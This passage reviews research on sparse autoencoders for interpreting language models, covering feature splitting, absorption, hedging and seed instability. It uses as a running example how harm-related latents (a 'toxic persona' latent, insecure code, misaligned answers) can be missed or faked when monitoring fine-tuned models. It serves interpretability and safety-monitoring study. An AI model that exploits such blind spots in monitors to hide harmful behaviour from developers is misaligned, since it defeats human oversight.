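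The first model has a general harm feature. Its directions for harm, code and advice, w_h, w_c and w_a, are perpendicular and have length one. Harmful code gives the activations w_h + w_c, and harmful advice gives w_h + w_a. A large SAE might learn these decoder vectors:

d₁ = (w_h + w_c)/√2 for harm in code

d₂ = (w_h + w_a)/√2 for harm in advice

The directions d₁ and d₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The second model has two features, one along each direction, and no general harm feature. Its later layers read each feature separately.

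As with the overlapping harmful features in the previous section, both models can have the same activations and differ only in what later layers read from them. An SAE trained to reconstruct those activations can't distinguish the models, however large its dictionary.

The sparsity penalty favours the split even in the first model, just as it favours one latent for "red triangle" over two. On harmful code, separate latents for harm and code would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent for harm in code would reconstruct the input equally well with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41.

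It is also unclear what should count as one concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. Under this definition, a latent that seems to mix several human concepts may match one set that the model groups together but people have no word for. For example, if a model groups insecure code with dangerous medical advice, a latent for both is a mixture only by human standards.

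### Signs that splits follow the model

Split latents usually have similar decoder vectors, which shows that they are related, but both explanations predict this similarity. True features in a tight cluster are close together, and so are combinations that share a part, like d₁ and d₂.

The effects of latents on the output are better evidence of how finely the model divides its concepts. Bricken and colleagues found that a broad latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing raised the probability of general continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder". A narrower latent from a larger dictionary, for "the" in machine learning texts, instead raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". SAEs are trained only on the activations, so any sensible effects a latent has on the output must come from the model.

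The base64 latents also differed in this way. The one for digits was much less likely to predict another digit, which makes sense because two digits in a row would normally form a single token. The split therefore reflects a difference that matters for predicting text.

The researchers also trained an SAE on a version of the transformer with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. The richer structure in the original therefore comes partly from what the transformer learned, not only from the text. Some latents recur across models. When Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers trained from different random starting points, the typical latent had a correlation of .72 with its closest counterpart in the other model.

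A sensible-looking hierarchy of latents is weaker evidence than it seems that the model organizes its concepts that way. Researchers often call one latent the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule can link unrelated latents. The rule made a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on the party names. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, so it became the parent of many unrelated latents.

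Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder vector to point partly in the direction of the child's concept, which they estimate with a probe. This removes the political "child" of time. They then build the hierarchy into a new kind of SAE, in which a child can be active only if its parent is. Because this design imposes a tree on the dictionary, finding one there is not evidence that the model has one.

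### Splits that come from the SAE

Some splits come from the SAE training objective rather than the model. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues, who used artificial data with exactly two features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents did better on the objective than the best possible dictionary of two. The objective can therefore reward hundreds of distinctions that aren't in the data.

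The same research found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, where at least ten latents together represented a position property with only two possible values. These latents responded to small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no apparent theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that they have different roles in the model.

*C²R* (2026) shows that, for an idealised pair of latents, the usual ways of enforcing sparsity favour splitting, or the related problem of absorption, over keeping the features separate when both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well. This happens because these methods count the active latents on each input separately and don't reward a latent for covering a whole concept.

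Feature splitting can hide the category that the model uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent for punctuation in general remains, even if that category is the one that affects the model's behaviour.

Choosing the right dictionary size requires knowing how many concepts there are. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this the granularity problem. An SAE with too few latents must leave concepts out or merge them, while one with too many has latents that are never active or several for the same concept. Judging whether there are too few or too many requires a list of concepts at an agreed level of detail, which nobody has for a language model.

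### No canonical set of units

If the model had one correct list of features, larger dictionaries should come closer to it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE to it. In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents trained on GPT-2 Small, 657 latents in the larger SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one. Adding these to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information, not just describing it more coarsely. One of the added latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar latent. Likewise, a model may represent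 harm in medical advice even if an SAE has no latent for it.

The remaining latents resembled ones in the smaller SAE. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, as in ordinary splitting. Others resembled several latents at once, which suggests that they combined those latents' concepts, as a latent for "red triangle" combines a colour and a shape.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a first. It had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, for the 49,152 decoder vectors, and used about four for each vector. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o mini picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20%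 by chance.

A latent for "harm in code" might break down into "harm" and "code" in the same way. That would fit the model with one general harm feature without ruling out the other model. Related features tend to have overlapping directions, so a real "Einstein" feature would also point partly towards "scientist". The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and its size and sparsity were also choices. As Shi and colleagues point out, it also works on the decoder vectors alone, without testing activations or changing the model's behaviour.

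Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. When they used single latents to detect known properties of text, such as sentiment or language, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset.

### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's random starting weights are an arbitrary choice, as is its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the trained SAE depends on these weights. They trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, then paired their latents to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

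| Model | Latents per SAE | SAEs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 2 | 30% of latents shared |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 2 | 42% shared |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 9 | About 35% found in only one SAE |

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trains a single SAE is therefore likely to miss some interpretable latents.

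Leask and colleagues found much more agreement, with 94% of latents matching between SAEs of the same size. They used far smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, the sparsity term in the basic SAE design. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with smaller dictionaries and with that penalty. SAEs that use the common alternative, keeping only the k largest latent values, were more sensitive to the random seed.

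The SAEs may mostly disagree about how to divide regions that they all identify. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that individual unstable latents rarely reappear with a new seed, but the low-dimensional subspaces they span do. For example, if harm in code and harm in advice lie in one plane, every run might recover that plane but represent it with a different pair of directions. The number of harmful latents in one SAE, and their labels, would then be weak evidence of how the model divides harm.

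Steering with the "toxic persona" latent works whether or not another SAE has such a latent. But the latents an SAE learns depend partly on its random seed, which is another reason to doubt that this latent's direction is a unit of the model.

### When two latents count as the same

All these comparisons depend on what makes two latents the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, November 2026) compares three measures. Decoder similarity is the cosine between two decoder vectors, activation similarity measures how much two latents are active together, and causal similarity measures how similarly the model's output changes when researchers remove one latent or the other.

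Decoder similarity and activation similarity can provably disagree completely, with one at 1 and the other at 0. Splitting can cause this when an SAE replaces a harm latent with two that keep its direction, one active only on code and the other only on advice. These two latents have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.

Causal similarity would be misleading here. Removing a latent changes nothing on inputs where it is inactive, so two latents that are never active together always have a causal similarity of 0. Changing harm in code can still affect harm in advice, because the latents for the two have the same direction and steering with one is the same as steering with the other.

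A latent can have low activation similarity even with its own parts. When a latent splits without changing direction, a part with a share q of its energy (the average of its squared activation) has an activation similarity of √q with the original. Two parts with equal energy would each score 0.71, but a part with a tenth of the energy would score only 0.32. With a cutoff of 0.7, the two equal parts would count as matches but the smaller part would not.

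Suvorikova and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no question with shares. They distribute the energy of each latent in one SAE among the latents of another, favouring those active on the same inputs. Two SAEs trained on a tiny model of children's stories each had a latent for words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly all of the first latent's energy (98.75%) went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's energy, so the first looks like part of the second rather than a copy. The researchers add that such shares don't establish that two latents have the same meaning or equal effects on the output.

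### Testing which distinctions the model acts on

A split shows that the activations contain a distinction. Whether the model uses that distinction depends on the later layers, so researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out.

Ablating a split latent isn't enough to show that the model itself has separate harm features. Removing the contribution of a "harm in code" latent won't change the model's answers to medical questions, because the latent is inactive on them. The edit would look perfectly selective even in a model with one general harm feature.

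A better test is to push along the direction for harm in code while the model answers medical questions, after correcting for that direction's overlap with the direction for harm in advice. With the decoder vectors from the earlier example, the corrected push is d₁ − 0.5d₂.

| Reading | Change after a push along d₁ | Change after a push along d₁ − 0.5d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| General harm, w_h | 0.71 | 0.35 |
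| Harm in advice, d₂ | 0.50 | 0 |

The uncorrected push raises both readings, so it could make the advice harmful in either model. The corrected push distinguishes the two models. If later layers read a general harm feature, the medical advice should still become more harmful. If they read harm in advice separately, the advice should stay harmless while the code becomes less secure.

The push also contains a code component, which could disrupt medical answers for reasons unrelated to harm. Researchers can control for this by using harmless examples of code and advice to build a push with the same code and advice components but no harm. They should also run the test in the other direction, from advice to code, and repeat it with SAEs trained from different seeds. If the result depends on the seed, it probably reflects how that SAE divided the space.

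Existing experiments come close to this test but don't settle the question. Vetter and colleagues found that the three strongest harmful latents in Gemma 2 9B led to different kinds of misaligned answers, so some distinctions among harmful latents affect behaviour. But they didn't show that these latents came from splitting a broader one, or correct for the overlap between their directions.

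## Feature absorption and hedging in sparse autoencoders

A latent that seems to represent harm may be active on threats and scams but inactive on insecure code. The SAE may cause this gap even if the model does treat insecure code as harmful. In feature absorption, one feature occurs only together with a more general one, and SAE training favours a dictionary in which the general latent stays off in those cases and a more specific latent supplies its direction. Dictionaries that are too small cause feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of features that have no latent of their own.

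### How a general latent gets a hole

Suppose a parent feature, "starts with S", and a child feature, "is the word *short*", have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length one. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activations are w₁ + w₂ for "short" and w₁ for other S-words.

A dictionary without absorption has one latent for each feature, with decoder vectors w₁ and w₂, and both latents are active on "short". An absorbing dictionary keeps w₁ for the first latent but gives the second the decoder vector (w₁ + w₂)/√2, so the second can reconstruct "short" perfectly by itself. This lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41, as with the single latent for harm in code.

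The first latent now has to stay off on "short", or the reconstruction would contain w₁ twice. An encoder vector of w₁ − w₂ keeps it off, because the vector's dot product is 1 with w₁ and 0 with w₁ + w₂. A researcher who looks at the words that activate this latent will probably name it "starts with S", although it detects "starts with S, except *short*".

Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the child latent takes over a growing share δ of the parent direction. Their proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer. If it keeps a length of one, the penalty on "short" is

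(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The first term is the parent latent's remaining activation, and the second is the child latent's activation. Their sum falls continuously from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so even a little absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Limiting the number of active latents similarly favors absorption.

The incentive depends on the hierarchy, in which the child feature never occurs without the parent. If the child sometimes occurred alone, the absorbing latent would reconstruct w₂ as w₁ + w₂, and the parent latent could not subtract the extra w₁ because activations can't be negative.

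Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present 25% of the time and each of the others 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features could occur only with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair, even though absorption lowers the pair's average penalty only from 0.30 to 0.27 at these rates. It still recovered the other two features.

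In a variant where the parent feature varied in strength, the parent latent usually stayed weakly active. With both features at 1, its activation was 0.22 and the child latent's was 1.27, which matches the formula at δ = 0.78. When the parent feature fell to 0.75, its latent switched off. Absorption was weaker when the child feature appeared without its parent 5% of the time, with the parent latent's activation at 0.67 when both features were present. Features in language models probably vary in strength and rarely form perfect hierarchies, so partial absorption may be common.

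### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the same first-letter task as in their splitting experiment. They tested SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. For each letter, they compared a probe trained on the model's activations with the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to that probe. The latents did worse than the probes in every SAE. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words, while in SAEs with many active latents per token, they missed fewer words but gave more false alarms.

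Latent 6510 in one layer-3 SAE seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "SHORT", activates instead.

The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe direction.

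The researchers then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They set each latent's activation to zero in turn and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had a much larger effect than removing any other latent. When they repeated the test after projecting the probe direction out of latent 1085, the ablation removed only the rest of the latent's contribution and had no significant effect. The model therefore gets the first letter of "short" from the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe direction.

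### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues first identify the latents that share a letter through ordinary splitting, such as those for "l" and "L". They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents activates. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

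The similarity condition is very weak, since about one random direction in nine would pass it in Gemma 2 2B. The metric therefore relies mostly on the ablation effect, and it doesn't repeat that test with the probe direction removed, so it may count some latents that affect spelling in another way. It also misses partial absorption and words whose letter information is spread over several latents. It stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later token.

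Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size, probably because larger dictionaries have more latents for single words. It also rose when fewer latents could be active, which makes it more valuable to leave one inactive. They found no clear pattern across layers.

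*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports absorption rates for Batch TopK, a common SAE design that limits the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. An SAE of this type with 65,536 latents had an absorption rate of 19% in Gemma 2 2B, and doubling the training data didn't reduce it. The rate was 15% in Llama 3 8B but only 0.7% in Qwen3 8B, so a rate measured in one model is weak evidence of the rate in another.

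All these rates are for spelling, where the hierarchy is perfect because "short" always starts with S. Value-related concepts are less strictly hierarchical. Insecure code is harmless in a security class, so a latent for insecure code might absorb only part of a harm feature, and this metric would miss it.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a smaller dictionary causes a different problem, hedging.

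Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the parent and child features described above. Ideally, its decoder vector would be w₁ and it would ignore the child. The squared reconstruction error would then be 0 when the parent occurs alone and 1 when both occur. Turning the vector 13 degrees towards the child gives 0.97w₁ + 0.23w₂. This raises the error to 0.05 for the parent alone but lowers it to 0.55 for both together. If the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, the average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. The SAE therefore reconstructs its inputs more accurately on average with a latent that mixes the two features.

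The researchers trained a single-latent SAE on data with these rates. The latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent, as this calculation predicts. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the child occurs only when the latent is already active.

Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, the latent for one mixes in some of the other, although a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they tend to occur apart, the latent mixes in a negative amount of the other feature, which the penalty doesn't prevent. When the features were independent, the latent contained only its own feature, but the SAE's constant offset included part of the missing one.

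| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Gets worse with | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | One occurs only, or almost only, with the other | Any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the general latent | Silent or weak in some cases, with a correct decoder vector | Other features mixed into both encoder and decoder vectors |

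To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs, added 64 new latents to each and continued training. They also continued training a copy of each SAE without the new latents. An old latent that had been hedging should lose the part of its decoder vector that belongs to a feature once that feature has its own latent. They measured how much the old latents' decoder vectors differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the result for random directions.

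In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even SAEs with 65,536 latents had some. In one case, a new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link stylesheets. The measure may also include some ordinary feature splitting, since a latent that covers a cluster of similar features would shift when a new latent takes over one of them.

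Language models probably have more features than any current SAE has latents, and most features are correlated with others. The researchers therefore expect hedging to be normal. A harm latent might include part of the features for violence or medical language only because those topics often occur with harm.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known remedy for absorption. Their latents are divided into nested groups, for example the first 128, the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary, and each group must reconstruct the activations on its own. The training loss sums the errors from all the groups. This encourages the SAE to place general features among the first latents, since those features help most when few latents are available.

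A hole in a general latent then increases the smallest dictionary's error. Suppose that dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On the word "short", its squared error is 1 if the "starts with S" latent is active and 2 if it is silent. In the full dictionary, the "short" latent can fill the hole.

However, the inner dictionaries are small, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption subtracts the child feature from the general latent's encoder vector, while hedging adds it. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in training so that the two effects would roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary.

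The researchers tested an SAE with five nested sizes on Gemma 2 2B, giving each size about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. It did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks, and absorption stayed low. But one of two tests that should measure the same thing favoured higher weights, and the researchers could not explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always balance absorption and hedging for every feature.

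Matryoshka SAEs still contain redundant latents that vary between training runs, and they take more computation to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to find the stable latents by training a Matryoshka SAE seven times, each time carrying over the encoder vectors of the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions. Only 197 of about 65,000 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds.

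### Other remedies

The Tree SAE's design prevents a parent latent from being completely inactive when its child is active. But the parent can still be too weak, and a specific latent attached to the wrong parent can still absorb the right one. In GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues found that the Tree SAE had less absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE, about as much as Matryoshka SAEs, and better reconstruction than either. The main drawback is more dead latents, which never activate because their parents leave nothing unexplained. The researchers reduced their number by periodically moving dead latents to parents with more unexplained activity.

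Jin and colleagues add a penalty for latents that seem to share a feature. For each latent, they find the other latent with the most similar decoder vector and compute

c²(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)

where c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors and ‖z‖ is the square root of a latent's summed squared activations over a whole batch. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with the rates from the toy model, the parent occurs alone 200 times and with the child 50 times. For the honest dictionary, the sum in brackets is √250 + √50, or 22.9. For the absorbing one, it is √200 + √100, or 24.1. The ordinary sparsity penalty ranks the two dictionaries the other way round.

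The sum alone would still have its minimum, 22.4, at partial absorption (δ = 1/3). The factor c² removes this incentive, because c² is zero when the decoder vectors are perpendicular and grows as they overlap.

The table compares this method with three others, including OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder vectors directly. The last two columns are for Gemma 2 2B. The output score is 1 if the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

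| Design | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3 8B | Average similarity to nearest latent | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% | .33 | .9621 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% | .10 | .9615 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% | .10 | .9628 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% | .19 | .9597 |

The Matryoshka SAE had a lower absorption rate than C²R, Jin and colleagues' method, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, although they describe C²R as consistently the best on absorption in repeated runs. They object that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less well, but the difference here is small. The Matryoshka SAE also did best on a test of how precisely edits to latents target one concept, scoring .037, compared with .023 for C²R and .005 for Batch TopK.

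C²R has a drawback for research on overlapping features because it pushes similar decoder vectors apart, even though features such as the months have overlapping directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. Low similarity between latents in an SAE trained with C²R is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the features in separate directions.

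A low absorption rate also doesn't rule out partial absorption. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on image data. They checked whether a parent latent's activation rises with that of its most active child, as it should if both detect the same thing at different levels of detail. They found that absorption damaged the hierarchies both when the parent didn't activate at all and when its activation fell as the child's rose ("soft" absorption).

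### What a hole shows about the model

Absorption is evidence that one property usually occurs with another in the data, but it doesn't show that the model organises its concepts in a hierarchy. The toy experiment used no language model, only artificial data in which one feature always accompanied another.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, found that SAEs also reflect real hierarchies of meaning. They use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one latent for a whole family, such as fruit, replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. Suppose k members of a family are active together, and each direction consists of a shared part plus a perpendicular part of its own with length α. If every active latent costs λ, separate latents cost λk. A single family latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

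λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The researchers compared this theory with SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, using word families from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For each family, they measured how much more closely the decoder vectors matched the shared direction than the members' own directions. The differences followed the predicted order, with correlations of −.61 at layer 6 and −.91 at layer 11 on families not used to develop the measure. These correlations did not appear in families with randomly swapped members.

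Zhang and colleagues also argue that hedging can't explain their result, because the encoder and decoder vectors of the layer-6 latents they checked were very similar (median cosine 0.94). But hedging changes both vectors in the same way, so this test wouldn't detect it. A mismatch between the two vectors is a sign of absorption. In the "short" example, full absorption lowers each latent's encoder-decoder cosine from 1 to 0.71. However, an encoder may also differ from the decoder to cancel interference between features that really overlap.

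As with splitting, the activations alone can't show whether a hole comes from the SAE or from the model. The absorbing dictionary would correctly describe a model with one feature for "S-words other than *short*", along w₁, and a separate one for "short", along w₁ + w₂.

The evidence suggests that the model represents the first letter of "short" with a general feature that it also uses for other S-words. Chanin and colleagues ran their SAE experiments on words held out from the probe's training, so the probe had to recognise the letter using a direction learned from other words. The ablation result suggests that the model also uses that direction to spell "short". Latent 6510's failure to fire on "short" therefore comes from the SAE's dictionary rather than from the model.

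Researchers could run the same test on a harm latent that does not activate on insecure code. They would first train a probe for harm on other kinds of harmful text and check whether it also detects harm in insecure code. They would then ablate the active code latents, once including their components along the probe direction and once excluding them, and measure whether the model still treats the code as harmful. If ablation has an effect only when it includes those components, the model is using its general harm direction for insecure code, even though the harm latent does not activate.

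## How dictionary artifacts distort measurements of spread

Absorption and splitting in an SAE can make value spread appear where none happened, or hide spread that did happen. A researcher who tracks values through an SAE's latents therefore needs to know how large these errors can be.

### False alarms, missed changes and dilution

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model has a direction w₁ for harm and a perpendicular direction w₂ for one specific kind of harm, such as insecure code. Suppose also that the SAE has learned the absorbing solution. Its general harm latent has the decoder vector w₁ but stays off whenever w₂ is present. Its specific latent responds only to w₂ and has the decoder vector (w₁ + w₂)/√2.

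The two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the model's own directions are at right angles. Steering with the specific latent at a strength of 1 raises the readings for harm and for insecure code by 0.71 each. The rise in harm is real, but it comes from the researcher's choice of vector, since steering along w₂ would have changed only insecure code.

Real absorption may distort similarities much less than this. For the word "short", the absorbing latent's similarity to the general direction was only 0.12, which is still almost six times the typical chance overlap in Gemma 2 2B. If a latent absorbs a share δ of a perpendicular direction, its similarity to that direction is δ/√(1 + δ²), so a share of about a fifth is enough to produce 0.209, the similarity between insecure-code and toxic latents in the same model.

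Fine-tuning adds further errors. Let p be a vector of length one along the harm direction, and let Δ stand for the change between the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text. If the dictionary stays fixed, then

p·Δh = Σ (p·dᵢ)Δzᵢ + p·Δe

The left side is the true change in harm. The sum is the latents' total contribution along the harm direction, and e is the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The first three rows of the table use the absorbing dictionary. In the last row, the harm latent has instead split into ten latents with the same direction, each covering a tenth of the prompts.

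| What fine-tuning changes | True change in harm | Change in the harm latent | Sum over all latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds w₂ alone | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Adds w₁ and w₂ | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Halves w₁ where both are present | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Raises w₁ by 0.5 on average | +0.5 | +0.05 in each of ten | +0.5 | 0 |

The first row shows a false alarm, because the SAE reconstructs a full unit of harm that the activations don't contain. In the second row, a researcher who watches only the latent labelled "harm" would miss the spread. The third row would mislead a developer checking whether safety training worked, because harm falls by half but no latent changes. In the last row, a rule that ignores changes below 0.1 would discard all ten latents, although a single broad latent would have been well above that threshold.

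Dilution is a realistic worry when the test set is small. The search that found the "toxic persona" latent ranked latents by their average rise in activation on 44 prompts. A latent that covers a tenth of the harmful cases would be active on only about four of those prompts.

Shi and colleagues describe similar failures. In one toy experiment, 22 latents had decoder vectors that closely matched a true feature, with cosine similarities above 0.90. Two of them never activated when the feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded dictionary as many as 17 never did. The reverse error also occurs. One SAE used 593 latents for a direction that had almost no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's outputs used two. Measuring spread by counting changed latents could therefore give a very large number for a shift in that one direction.

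### Stable activations, unstable latents

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, first directly and then through an SAE. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving maths problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three tasks used 2,000 training examples each, and the last used 50. The SAEs came from Google's public collection for the original model and stayed fixed.

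The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and the fine-tuned model on the same held-out text. The latents are from the largest dictionary, which has about 262,000 of them.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | .996 | .874 | .960 | .557 |
| Maths | .996 | .894 | .968 | .708 |
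| Refusal | .998 | .898 | .980 | .707 |
| Tool calling | .999 | .949 | .976 | .873 |

Chopra interprets the gap as hidden change, with features shifting beneath activations that look stable. This is plausible because a constant offset shared by all texts can keep raw cosine similarity high even when the rest of the activation changes. Suppose the offset makes up 90% of an activation's squared length and fine-tuning leaves it alone. An overall similarity of .96 then means that the remaining part has a similarity of only .60, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The SAE subtracts a constant offset before encoding, so its latents would reflect the change that the raw similarity hides.

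The encoder could also exaggerate a small change. These SAEs set a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, so a latent with a threshold of 1 drops from 1.01 to 0 when its input falls by 0.02. Splitting makes this worse because a slight shift in the activations can turn one split latent off and another on. If their decoder vectors have a similarity of 0.96, the reconstructions before and after the shift also have a similarity of 0.96, but the latents have a similarity of 0.

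*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) provides independent evidence that small changes in input can disturb latents this much. It places nouns in the sentence "This is a …", adds up to five compatible adjectives, and checks which latents stay active on the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active. The set of active latents changed far more than people's sense of the concept did. Some of that change may come from the model, which can represent a noun differently after an adjective. But in artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs kept the original latents when a second feature appeared, so the instability isn't inevitable.

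The tool-calling row suggests that the size of the raw change doesn't fully explain how much the latents change. At layer 22, tool calling changed the activations slightly more than refusal training did, yet its latents changed much less. Either the two kinds of training moved the activations in different directions, or the test texts differed in how close their latents were to the threshold. A simple control would be to add random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original activations and measure how far the latent similarity falls. Chopra's paper reports no such control, so for now .557 is better evidence that the latents changed than that the model's concepts did.

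Chopra also asked which latents fine-tuning disturbs, and concluded that fine-tuning isn't "fully surgical" because it affects features unrelated to the task. A language model sorted descriptions of the disturbed latents into categories, including one for unrelated material. For the same model and the same tool-calling training, the share of unrelated latents at layer 22 was 42.5% with a dictionary of 16,000 latents, 26% with 65,000 and 12% with 262,000. Most of the apparent effect on unrelated features therefore disappeared with the largest dictionary. At layer 7 there was no consistent trend, and for maths the share rose from 30% to 50%.

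The paper's conclusion that safety training disturbs early layers most also depends on how latents are counted. It rests on 30 latents switching on or off at layer 7 and only ten at layer 22. These counts differ because the analysis keeps the ten most disturbed latents for each direction of change that it flags as unusual, and it flagged three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Both similarity measures in the table show a larger change at layer 22.

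### Dictionaries shared between two models

An SAE trained only on the original model may lack latents for whatever fine-tuning added. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Each latent has one decoder vector for each model, and researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors. If the lengths are equal, the latent belongs to both models. If one vector is much longer, the latent mostly describes that vector's model.

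*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) argues that the usual crosscoder misses the changes that matter in narrow fine-tuning. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct activations with a limited number of active latents, and a small, rare change barely affects the reconstruction error. For example, if fine-tuning affects one token in a hundred and accounts for 4% of the activations' squared length on those tokens, a latent that captures the change perfectly explains only about 0.04% of the total. Training therefore favors latents for common features, which reduce the error more.

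Their version adds a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves a fifth of the latents for shared features and excludes them from that prediction, so the other latents have to predict the difference. The researchers also had each model answer the same prompts, then ran both models on both sets of answers, which concentrates the training data on text where the models differ.

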